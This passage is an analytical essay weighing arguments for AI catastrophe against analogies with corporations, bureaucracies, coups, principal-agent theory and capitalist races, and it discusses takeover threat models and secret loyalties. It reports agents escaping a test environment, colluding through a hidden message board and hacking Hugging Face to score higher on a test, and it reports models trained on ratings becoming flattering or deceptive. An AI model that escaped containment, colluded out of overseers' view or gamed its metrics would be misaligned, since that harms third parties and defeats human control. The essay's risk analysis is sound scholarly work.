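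Companies also look so safe partly because governments, which are more powerful, restrain them. No government would let a company keep its own nuclear missiles, and a government would probably stop a company that began to rival it. If an AI were more powerful than humanity, nothing could restrain it in this way except, perhaps, other AIs.

Still, most governments have not produced the catastrophe either. None has ruled the whole world or lasted forever. They also differ from companies in purpose, since a state is at least supposed to serve its citizens. Their record shows that large organizations can do enormous harm even when people carry out every order. It doesn't show that an agent with bad goals will end up in control of everything, and it is hard to say whether it strengthens or weakens the argument for AI catastrophe overall.

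### Why soldiers rarely seize power

A commenter on Jenner and Treutlein's post pointed to a different weakness in step III. Some AI might be able to take over the world of 2022, the commenter argued, but the world will change. People will get better at controlling AI, and they can use some AI systems to monitor others. So an AI may do better for itself by working within markets and law, where people own most of the property, than by trying to seize power.

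Grace had made a similar argument about her own goals. She wants a good romance, and ruling the universe might help with that, but it would take so many resources and be so difficult that she never considers it. An AI trying to maximize Amazon's market share within the law might sell people far too much without finding that killing them was its best strategy.

The commenter drew an analogy with soldiers. A man with a sword and shield could beat one civilian but not a small organized crowd. Weapons have since made each soldier far more powerful, and if that trend were all that mattered, one soldier would eventually be able to conquer the world. In 1532 the Spanish began their conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 men. Yet today no single soldier can take over even a small city. The closest a soldier can come is a military coup, which requires persuading a large part of the army. Most soldiers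 don't want a coup, and those who do have trouble trusting each other, since anyone who joins has already shown a willingness to break promises.

The analogy helps distinguish being powerful from being more powerful than everyone else combined. Modern weapons strengthened the soldiers who defend a government as well as those who might attack it, and AI could do the same. The Spanish conquest of the Inca shows what can happen when only one side has the advantage, though the Spanish also had local allies and arrived just after a civil war.

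But coups fail largely because they need people's cooperation, and AI may remove that need. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson gives the example of Ghana, which could not function well unless other parts of society went along with its new rulers. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace those people. That would help a human dictator with obedient AI as much as it would help a misaligned system.

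Copying also changes the problem of trust, because a colonel has to guess what the other colonels will do, whereas two copies of a model may react to the same opportunity in the same way. Overseers benefit from copying too, since they can put copies of a model through thousands of staged chances to misbehave, which no army can do with a colonel. These tests are reliable only if the model can't tell them from real opportunities.

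There is now some evidence about whether AI agents will work together without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to figures from the investigation quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents went further. This makes it hard to maintain that secret coordination is too difficult for AI agents. But the agents all belonged to one company, so the incident is weaker evidence about agents that work for rival owners, and hacking another firm is a much smaller feat than taking over a country.

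In the discussion, Jenner and Treutlein's side conceded that their post had not dealt well with the idea of AIs working within the system. They thought collusion would become fairly likely at some point, but didn't want their argument to depend entirely on it. They also worried about a *fast takeoff*, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it before society can adapt. An AI that will soon outgrow human institutions has little reason to respect them. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 25%, we can be at most 75% confident that AIs will stay within those institutions.

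They also raised a gradual loss of control, in which AIs obey the law and people legally own everything but find it increasingly hard to get what they want. The commenter answered that people already deal with companies smarter than they are, and sometimes buy a bad product because of good marketing, but live much better than people did in the Stone Age. That answer assumes that the benefits will keep outweighing the tricks as the sellers get smarter.

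### What a longer argument has to rest on

Grace's reductio refutes the short argument for AI catastrophe. The argument needs more than the claim that AI will be smarter than any person and have the wrong goals, because the same can be said of an oil company.

The longer argument depends on AI having features that corporations lack, and the evidence for those features is uneven. Two are hard to deny: AI agents can already carry out long tasks without staff who might refuse, and they work faster than people. The Hugging Face incident makes coordination between agents a practical concern, at least inside one company. It is still a forecast that AI will become more powerful than humanity as a whole before anyone can reliably control it. Whether that happens depends mostly on how much further AI can improve and how quickly developers make those improvements, and we can learn almost nothing about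 either from four centuries of companies run by people.

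## Bureaucracies and the checks that human staff provide

A bureaucracy, such as a tax office, is an organization that works through fixed posts, written records and general rules. People have compared AI to bureaucracies and drawn opposite conclusions. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think a language model is one more impersonal system for handling information, rather than a creature that might rebel. Others think AI could do officials' work better than officials do and would follow orders more faithfully. Both conclusions depend on what human staff contribute to a bureaucracy, including the trouble they cause.

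### Useful summaries and what they leave out

*Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023) begins with a cartoon that circulates among people who worry about AI. It shows a language model as a shoggoth behind a friendly mask. Shoggoths are shapeless servants in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction that rebelled against their makers. Farrell and Shalizi keep the comparison but describe markets and bureaucracies as older shoggoths.

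*Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023), a longer version of the essay, explains what markets, bureaucracies and language models have in common. Modern societies are too large for people to know everyone they deal with, so people rely on summaries. A carmaker can buy batteries on price alone, without knowing how anyone mines lithium. A tax office sorts millions of strangers into categories and applies the same rule to everyone in a category. A language model condenses an enormous body of text, so its users can draw on what millions of people wrote without reading it.

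In *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi call such a summary a *coarse-graining*. It keeps some features of a complicated thing and discards others that may matter a great deal to somebody. They take an example from the historian William Cronon's work on nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. Because each grade covered a range of quality, grain elevator owners could gain an advantage by mixing the grain they bought from farmers.

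Suppose the top grade allows up to 4% dirt. One farmer brings wheat with 2% dirt and gets the top price, but nothing extra for its being so clean. Another brings wheat with 6% dirt and gets a lower price. The elevator owner mixes equal amounts:

(2% + 6%) / 2 = 4%

All of it now sells as top grade, and the owner keeps the difference. Farmers felt that someone was robbing them, but they found it hard to challenge a system that looked purely technical.

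A language model can shift power in the same way. Suppose an agency uses one to summarize 50,000 public comments on a proposed rule. The political scientist Daniel Berliner, whom Farrell and Shalizi cite, argues that such systems are good at finding common themes but poor at spotting a rare comment with information new to officials. The summary will reflect a campaign's 10,000 similar letters but may omit a comment from the one engineer who has noticed that the rule would make a bridge unsafe. Better models will presumably miss less, but nobody can look up what a model tends to leave out the way a farmer could read the definitions of the Chicago grades.

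### The category error claim and AI agents

Farrell and Shalizi, with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, argue that treating large models as emerging agents with their own motives is a category error, like asking what a library wants. They think people have often made the same mistake about nations and markets, which can seem to have a will of their own. If they are right, the fear of a misaligned superintelligence is based on a misunderstanding.

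Their comparison leaves out a difference that Shalizi himself points to in *On Shoggothim* (2023), where he writes that markets, corporations and states "actually run on human beings". A tax office stops when its clerks stay home, but a language model has already learned from its training text and needs only computers to keep working.

The claim fits a model that answers one question and stops. But developers also connect models to software tools, let them work through many steps, and train them by rewarding finished tasks. Farrell and Shalizi reply that an optimizer, a system that searches for whatever scores highest, adjusts a language model's numbers during training, but the finished model is not an optimizer itself. They also cite research by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, who found that models tend to become a "hot mess" as they reason for longer.

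Agents keep getting better at long tasks, so incoherence is not a firm limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports measurements by the evaluator METR showing that the length of task AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months. In March 2024 Anthropic's best model managed tasks that take a person about four minutes. Agents now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day.

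The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to reconcile with the category error claim. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They did so to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Unlike a library catalogue, the agents found and carried out a long series of steps toward a goal, including steps their makers had tried to prevent. The attack does not show that they had ambitions of their own, because people had chosen the goal.

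Farrell and Shalizi could answer that the agents were recombining what people have written about hacking. That may be true, but it would make no difference to Hugging Face. A system can be a threat if it reliably picks steps that lead to a harmful outcome, whether or not it wants anything in the way a person does. The category error claim is a good reason not to read desires into a chatbot's friendly or sinister manner, but it gives little reason to expect that systems built to act won't do so.

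### Officials who would obey at once

Herbert Simon, who studied both administration and AI, explained bureaucracy by the limits of the human mind. People can consider only a few options at once, forget things and are short of time, so they settle for decisions that are good enough. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) could lift these limits. They define AGI as AI that at least equals people at all decision-making tasks.

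Bullock and his co-authors describe two ways to use AI in a bureaucracy. One is a single vast system that copies itself to work on many tasks at once. The other keeps the existing posts and fills them with AI agents. A policy analyst's job might go to a group of agents, with one reading the licensing rules, another checking case law and a third asking outsiders for data, while a human administrator approves or rejects the result. They also expect agencies to follow the wishes of elected legislatures more closely.

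Using AI in bureaucracies would bring some real gains. The US tax authority audits many poor families who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for a crude program to check. A more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich.

But they also give an example of perfect obedience to rules. Tesla's self-driving software learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs at empty junctions. This is illegal, but police usually let it pass. Once software did it, regulators could see every instance, and in 2022 Tesla had to recall the update. If a government enforced all its laws this way, people would lose the leeway that officials now give them. The authors also warn that AI could leave very few people making the decisions.

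Ball (2025), in *Where We Are Headed*, describes the attraction for the person at the top. Dean Ball wrote the essay shortly before joining the White House, where he was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A chief executive's order, he writes, loses some fidelity at each level of a company. Someone misunderstands it, ignores it, or follows it to the letter in order to make it fail. If each of six levels preserves 90% of what the boss intended, then

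0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

and only about half of it reaches the bottom. AI agents, Ball predicts, will hear "jump" and all ask "how high?" He notes that this is happening just as Trump promotes the theory of the *unitary executive*, which holds that the president has complete control of the executive branch.

Ball doubts that firms run this way will be straightforwardly better. He expects them to vary more, since more will depend on the few people in charge. In 2025 he also doubted that AI would fully automate jobs within a few years, because even 99% reliability is far from perfect. The behavior he counts as lost fidelity also stops bad orders. An official who stalls a sensible reform will probably stall an illegal arrest too, so a leader who removes this resistance also removes a check on illegal orders.

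Farrell and Shalizi believe such ideas have already done damage. They write that speculation about AGI helped inspire DOGE, Elon Musk's 2025 project to cut the US federal government. DOGE tried to use language models and agents for open-ended tasks, often very badly. Shortly after the 2024 election, one of the two asked a person close to DOGE whether firing many expert staff would endanger national security. The person said it would not matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to cut most of those jobs anyway.

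A single conversation cannot show how much this belief drove the cuts, and Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge that the cuts had many causes. Bullock's *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* came out in March 2025, after DOGE had begun, so it cannot have started the project. In it, Bullock warned that moving too fast, with too few safeguards, could lead to AI surveillance. Still, the conversation shows how much a policy can depend on the date in a forecast, because a government that fires its experts loses them immediately and has nothing to replace them with if the forecast is wrong.

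### Goals that have no common scale

Farrell and Shalizi's main objection is that officials do much more than carry out instructions. They take an example from Simon and two co-authors, who described the Work Projects Administration, a US jobs agency of the 1930s and 1940s. The agency was supposed to help the unemployed immediately and to revive the economy, two aims that often required different projects.

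Suppose the agency can afford one of two projects. Clearing parks would employ 1,000 people this winter. Building a road would employ only 300, but would bring trade to the region for years. If *J* stands for jobs and *T* for trade, a computer can find the project with the highest value of

*aJ* + *bT*

as soon as someone has chosen the weights *a* and *b*. No amount of data about parks and roads reveals what the weights should be. Officials at every level make choices like this and revise their goals as they go, so the work is partly political even far below the minister. Farrell and Shalizi conclude that AI cannot replace bureaucracy in the way enthusiasts promise.

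This is a good argument against the idea of a neutral machine that finds the best policy, but it is less convincing as an argument that AI cannot do the job. Officials do not know exactly how much weight each goal should get either, and Farrell and Shalizi's complaint that nobody could measure whether a language model had balanced the goals well applies to officials too. Officials make a decision, give reasons and take responsibility for it. A language model can do the first two, but that leaves no one to take responsibility.

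The objection also offers no reassurance about a ruler who does not care about balancing goals, since someone who wants to hold on to power can put up with a badly run jobs agency. Farrell and Shalizi themselves say that DOGE went ahead even though the AI often did the work badly.

They also make what they call a hesitant bet that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control from the top than either critics or supporters expect. China's leaders have judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate the numbers. If the leaders turn to AI-written reports, their subordinates can slant the documents the AI reads. The prediction is plausible as long as people write those documents, but subordinates would have less influence if AI agents also collected the information.

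Distortion by human staff is not always a safeguard. Before the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests when the leadership most needed accurate figures, and the central government took grain based on the exaggerated ones.

### Deterrence, and what an AI has to lose

Economists call the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests, when you cannot fully observe them, the *principal-agent problem*. The principal is the person who delegates a task and the agent is the one who does it. One solution is to make cheating a bad bet. If *p* is the chance of detection, *F* the penalty and *g* the gain from cheating, a calculating agent stays honest when

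*p* × *F* > *g*

Suppose a builder offers a safety inspector $2,000 to pass a faulty staircase, and the inspector has a 5% chance of getting caught. To deter the inspector, the penalty has to be worse than losing $2,000 / 0.05 = $40,000. Losing a career and perhaps going to prison is worse than that for nearly everyone.

It is hard to say what *F* would be for an AI. It has no salary or career, and Bullock and colleagues note that nobody can punish it as they could a human offender. Its operators could switch it off, but if its aims do not depend on that particular copy, it loses little while other copies keep running. They could also retrain it, which is a penalty only if the system cares about keeping its present aims, or give it less compute. Each of these might work on some systems, but people would need to know a system's aims to tell which would work on it. They can guess what would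 deter a human, because almost everyone dislikes prison, but guessing is much harder for an AI whose aims nobody chose.

Even certain detection may not be enough, because *p* cannot exceed 1 and the condition fails whenever *g* is larger than *F*. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month has almost nothing to lose, so even a small gain from cheating could outweigh any penalty.

Overseers of AI do have advantages that employers lack. They can record everything an agent does on their machines, which raises *p*. More importantly, they can try to train the agent not to want to cheat, which would reduce *g* to zero. This works only if training produces the aims that the developers intended.

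### The economists' evidence and its limits

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and some come to seek influence for its own sake. Eventually many of them fail at the same time and people lose control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson replied that this account does not fit economists' research on agents. Agents who are hard to monitor can sometimes collect an *agency rent*, which is income beyond the minimum needed to get them to do the job. Hanson thought Christiano's story required rents far larger than any in that research.

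In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong replied to Hanson that human agents betray their principals badly when they can get away with it. Hanson's evidence comes from societies where courts and rivals usually prevent this, but Armstrong thinks we cannot count on institutions to catch and punish powerful AI.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson then reviewed the literature in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and concluded that it offers little evidence for or against either side. They asked Christiano whether his story needed unusually large agency rents, and he said it did not. AI systems could collect ordinary rents for years, then use the resources they had saved to do serious damage. If an employee spends his wages on a gun and shoots his employer, the employer's loss isn't an agency rent.

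The literature is no more informative about accidents, in which an AI does something harmful that nobody foresaw. Most of its models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out such surprises. Carlier and Davidson also looked for models in which the principal is less capable than the agent, and found only two papers after a long search and conversations with specialists in contract theory. Small changes in a model's assumptions also change its results a great deal, so a finding about sales staff may not hold for any other kind of agent.

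Hanson was not persuaded. He wrote in the discussion that every theory makes assumptions someone can attack, and that real employers are often unaware of what their employees might do. He also objected to the summary of his position, since he had said only that people who think AI will be radically different from other agents should have to argue for it. That is a fair demand. Part of the argument is already available, because AI can be copied and doesn't face ordinary penalties, and both differences matter in the economists' own models. How much they matter is still uncertain.

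Carlier and Davidson expected that people would quickly notice if they could not hold AI systems to their tasks, and would stop using them. A commenter doubted this, and events in 2026 give each side some support. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training. People did notice and stop, as Carlier and Davidson expected, but only temporarily.

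*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the principal-agent comparison to AI agents that delegate to other AI agents. It treats an agent that secretly pursues its own goals as a case of hidden information, which economists have long studied. Hanson advised Carlier and Davidson to look for similarly strange situations in the past, and they proposed military security, where guards have sometimes killed the rulers they protected. Penalties helped keep most other rulers safe, but so did a plotter's need for help from other people, any of whom might refuse or talk.

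### Five hundred officials and five hundred copies

Suppose a president gives an illegal order that needs 500 officials to carry it out, and each has a 1% chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7%. Now suppose 500 copies of one AI model do the work, and the model has the same 1% chance of refusing. If whatever makes one copy refuse makes all of them refuse, there is really only one decision, and the chance that nobody refuses is 99%.

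Partial automation has an effect as well, because it reduces the number of people who have to know:

| People needed | Chance that nobody refuses or reports |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 5 | 95% |

The weak point is the assumption of independence. Officials in the same office have had the same training, fear the same boss and watch what their colleagues do. Suppose that nine times out of ten, fear or careful selection of staff means that nobody would refuse, and that one time out of ten each official has a 10% chance of refusing. The average is still 1%, but the chance that nobody refuses is now

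0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9

or about 90%. A frightened civil service can therefore be almost as compliant as a set of copies, which helps to explain why so many governments have found people to carry out terrible orders. One refusal may also achieve nothing if the leader can replace the person who refused.

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so one copy of a model might refuse an order that another would follow. But whoever gives the order can delete the copy that refused and start another, and a copy with no outside connection cannot contact a journalist.

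On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to pass the warning up the chain of command. He reported a malfunction instead, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the false alarm. Petrov did not refuse an order to fire, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion. But he later told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that the others had learned to obey orders. If he was right, another officer might have passed the warning on as real.

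If every shift had used copies of one model, it would not have mattered who was on duty, because either all the copies would have had Petrov's judgment or none would. The same is true of illegal orders. If a developer trains a model that refuses them 99% of the time, 500 copies are a much better safeguard than 500 frightened officials. When the staff are copies of one model, the outcome depends on who trains it and whether anyone can retrain it later.

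### Coups that need fewer people

Davidson has since studied what happens when that person wants to seize power. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes several ways to do this without much human help. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could give a model a *secret loyalty*, so that it appears to serve its users but works for the insider, even after the army has bought it. A small group could also keep the strongest systems to itself and use them to plan and hack.

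To restore the checks that people used to provide, the report recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders inspect them for secret loyalties, and make sure that no small group has sole access to the most capable systems. These proposals are reasonable, but they depend on companies and governments accepting limits on their own power. For example, a president who controls a model's weights could have someone train the refusals away.

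This threat model does not require misalignment, since the plotter wants a perfectly obedient AI. But a commenter on the report pointed out that a person who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with the job and has few human helpers left to control it. An AI with other aims would then be in a very good position to keep the power for itself.

### Staff at the AI companies

AI companies are the first places where AI might replace the people who could object to what it does. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee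 Open Letter*). By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The statement shows that staff can organize quickly across rival companies. It is weaker evidence that they would defy their employers, because the employers largely agreed with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and OpenAI issued a statement of support. The signatories also asked only for the ability to slow down later, not for anyone to stop work. Even with their employers' backing, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, were anonymous on a first-day copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted online in *Pacing the Frontier*.

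A different letter came closer to testing staff independence. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged them to resist military pressure for looser limits on AI, after the Pentagon penalized Anthropic for refusing some uses. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take the work Anthropic had turned down, so the employees were asking them to give up potential business.

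Employees have influence over a company because it needs them, and AI is taking over more of their work. In June 2026 The Next Web reported that Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports a higher share. AI is also getting better at deciding what to build. In an internal experiment at Anthropic, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. The Next Web points out that such decisions make up much of day-to-day research.

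Anthropic still needs its researchers. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company did not believe AI had made its research even twice as fast. But staff could lose much of their ability to stop a bad project well before AI does all the work. Suppose an executive wants to give a model a secret loyalty. If the job takes 100 engineers who each have an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the plan will probably leak. If AI does enough of the work that only five engineers are needed, the plan will probably stay secret.

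Even a company that still depends on its engineers may not slow down when they want it to. "Pacing the Frontier" says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If the staff of one company refuse to automate its research, its rivals can still automate theirs.

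## Capitalism and competition between firms

An AI company that slows down alone is like a factory that cleans its waste water while its rivals dump theirs in the river. Many people conclude that the danger from AI is the familiar danger of capitalism, but they mean different things by this. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang says that fear of AI is really fear of capitalism. The philosopher Nick Land says that capitalism is itself a runaway intelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander and the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch argue that competition will push the people who build and use AI toward outcomes none of them wants.

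Only the argument about competition is mainly a threat model, meaning an account of what would cause the harm, how it would happen and what could stop it. Chiang's claim is mostly an explanation of why some people worry about AI, and Land's is a theory of history.

### Chiang's diagnosis

Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilization to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang thinks this AI resembles a technology startup, which also aims to grow exponentially and crush its competitors. He finds the idea of superintelligence so vague that one could just as well imagine a machine that spends all its time proving theorems. He concludes that technologists who imagine a ruthless monopolist instead are describing themselves. He does not think their warnings are a trick to distract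 the public, because then Mark Zuckerberg should have been issuing the loudest ones, and Zuckerberg was fairly complacent about AI.

Chiang put the idea more broadly in a 2021 interview, quoted in the post *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, saying that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism." He asked how much anyone would fear a new technology in a world run like Denmark, with universal health care and perhaps a basic income.

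Alexander answered Chiang's 2017 essay in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agrees that companies resemble imagined AIs in pursuing one target and ignoring most of what people value. But he argues that a resemblance does not refute anything, since fusion power plants would resemble stars and nobody infers from this that fusion power is impossible. Alexander, a psychiatrist, also distrusts Chiang's amateur psychology. He has seen people hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, decide that she must be projecting her own feelings, and then learn that the husband was abusing the children. He adds that Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky developed the worry about AI before the technology industry took an interest, so it did not start with Silicon Valley billionaires.

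Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, since Chiang was writing about capitalism and only using AI to illustrate it. One of them noticed that Chiang's essay does not work as an argument against AI risk. If AI would be dangerous in the way that capitalism is, then AI is safe only if capitalism is safe, and Chiang thinks capitalism is dangerous.

Chiang's own threat model is about concentrated power. In 2017 he worried that Google, Facebook and Amazon had become almost impossible to avoid. In a 2023 New Yorker essay, he compared AI to the consulting firm McKinsey. According to TIME's summary, he argues that AI will worsen inequality and weaken workers unless the structure of the economy changes. Chiang doubts that AI will develop goals of its own and stop people from turning it off, according to the trade publication NAB Amplify.

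This model does not require AI to have aims that nobody chose, since it also covers an employer who uses obedient software to cut wages. A welfare state like Denmark's would reduce the harm from lower wages. It would do nothing about an agent that learned in training to keep its own processes running, because unemployment pay does not affect what an agent learns.

### Land's runaway intelligence

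Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, takes the comparison between capitalism and AI literally. His essay "Machinic Desire" (1993) describes the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that builds itself out of its enemy's resources. He is describing a feedback loop in which firms spend their profits on better machines, the machines bring in more profit, and the whole system gets more intelligent because intelligence is profitable. In his account, people are useful parts of the system for now, and he does not want to stop the process.

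The loop exists, and AI companies that spend their revenue on compute are a good example. But a process can sustain its own growth without having a plan, as a forest fire does. Land also doesn't explain what would stop the harm, so it is hard to see what would count against his theory. Governments have banned child labor and leaded gasoline even though both were profitable, and anyone who holds that capital always prevails has to explain those bans.

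### Races that nobody wants to run

Alexander had been reading Land, among other writers, when he wrote *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is an ancient god who demanded child sacrifice, and Allen Ginsberg used the name in a poem for everything he hated about modern industrial society. Alexander uses it for situations in which everyone gives up something valuable to keep ahead of the others and everyone ends up worse off. Unlike Land, he does not think anyone is in charge. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* quotes his remark that speaking of the system as an agent "throws into relief the degree to which the system ...".

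One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1. A filter stops a farm's waste and costs $300 a month. If *k* of the other farms have no filter, a farmer earns

with a filter: 1,000 − 300 − *k* = 700 − *k*
without a filter: 1,000 − 1 − *k* = 999 − *k*

A farmer who turns off the filter earns $299 more, whatever the others do. If every farmer does this, they all earn nothing, although each could have earned $700.

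The blog Nintil objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. That would not be enough in this lake. A farmer without a filter costs the other 999 farmers $999 in total. If being 95% selfish means valuing a neighbor's dollar at five cents, the farmer counts this as a loss of about $50, and would need to value the neighbor's dollar at 30 cents to keep the filter on. But even selfish farmers would vote for a rule requiring everyone to use filters, since it would raise their own income from nothing to $700. So the trap lasts only as long as nobody can make and enforce such a rule.

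Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, thinks that actual competition is looser than the perfect competition imagined by people who despair over these traps. Under perfect competition, anyone who refuses to sacrifice something for an advantage loses to someone who will. In practice, kingdoms do not reliably expand until they break, and coffee companies do not keep putting poison in the coffee to save money.

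Coordination is easier among AI developers than among the farmers on the lake, because there are only a few leading developers and they can watch each other. But a developer has less reason to act alone. A farmer who keeps a filter on certainly removes some waste, while a developer who stops work may achieve very little if a rival builds the same system six months later. So even a developer who cares a lot about other people can decide to carry on.

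In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021), Critch imagines how this race could end in a "multipolar" world, meaning one with many powerful actors instead of one. In his story, companies buy software that can do their managers' jobs, and companies without it fall behind. The most automated firms, in fields such as mining, construction and robotics, increasingly trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so people have little reason to sue them. Countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

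Critch tells this story several times, with the same ending. In one version software replaces the managers first, in another the engineers, and in a third the banks automate instead of falling behind. He compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If you distract one person, the others keep walking, and the distracted person soon catches up. He concludes that aligning or shutting down a single company would not be enough, because the pressure on the others would remain.

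### How firms come to chase the wrong thing

Competition also favors goals that are easy to measure, as Christiano describes in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and count which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick count shows whether it worked. Similarly, police can lower the number of reported crimes more easily than they can prevent crime.

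Firms drift toward measurable goals by a series of ordinary steps:

1. Customers want something that is hard to measure, such as good advice.
2. A firm measures a substitute, such as the rating that customers give the advice.
3. It tries many versions of its product and keeps the one with the highest rating.
4. Some versions got high ratings by helping people and others by flattering them.
5. Firms that keep the top scorers grow, and their rivals copy them or shrink.

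AI makes the third step much more powerful, since a company can test far more versions. Suppose that a chatbot's rating is the sum of its usefulness and its flattery, which vary independently from version to version. Usefulness has a standard deviation of 10 points and flattery one of 20. The ratings then have a standard deviation of

√(10² + 20²) ≈ 22.4

and flattery accounts on average for 20² / (10² + 20²), or 80%, of a top version's lead.

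| Versions tested | Lead of the best-rated version | From usefulness | From flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 points | 7 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 72 points | 14 | 58 |

(The first row does not add up exactly because of rounding.) Testing more versions doubles the usefulness of the winner, which benefits customers, but it also doubles the flattery. Whether customers are better off overall depends on how much harm the flattery does.

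Experiments with language models have produced the same pattern. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), the paper that Language Log discusses, El and Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Simulated customers cannot sue or warn their friends, though, so the results in a real market might be less extreme.

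The post *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raises three objections to Christiano but does not call any of them decisive. As the post summarizes his argument, its most important assumption is that the gap between easy and hard goals is wider for machine learning than for people and their institutions. This is open to doubt, because a language model can read 50,000 complaints that a manager could only count, which might make customers' real wishes easier to measure than before. The firm would still need to check that the model had understood the complaints, and a rating would be the cheapest way to do that.

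### Why firms and states have needed people

Firms have pursued profit for centuries, yet most of what they sell is useful to somebody. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this is because institutions have needed people. A company needs workers to make its products and customers to buy them, and customers get their money mainly by doing work that somebody finds useful. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to labor.

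States have needed people too, because they wanted educated workers to compete economically and motivated soldiers to fight wars. This gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. The rulers of *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Even dictators have needed police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

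Kulveit and his co-authors find a similar check in culture. A belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear along with them, which limited how harmful a successful belief could be.

AI could remove all of these checks, even if every system does what its user asks. A company that replaces its workers with AI no longer has to pay them. If other companies do the same, people have less to spend, and more of the economy serves companies and machines. A state that taxes AI profits and uses AI police loses little by ignoring its citizens. AI systems could also write and spread ideas without human help, so an idea that harmed people would no longer die out with them.

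An early case of culture spread by machines is Sydney, an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and those posts entered the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out Sydney-like behavior in models from other companies. Kulveit and his co-authors say this has done little harm.

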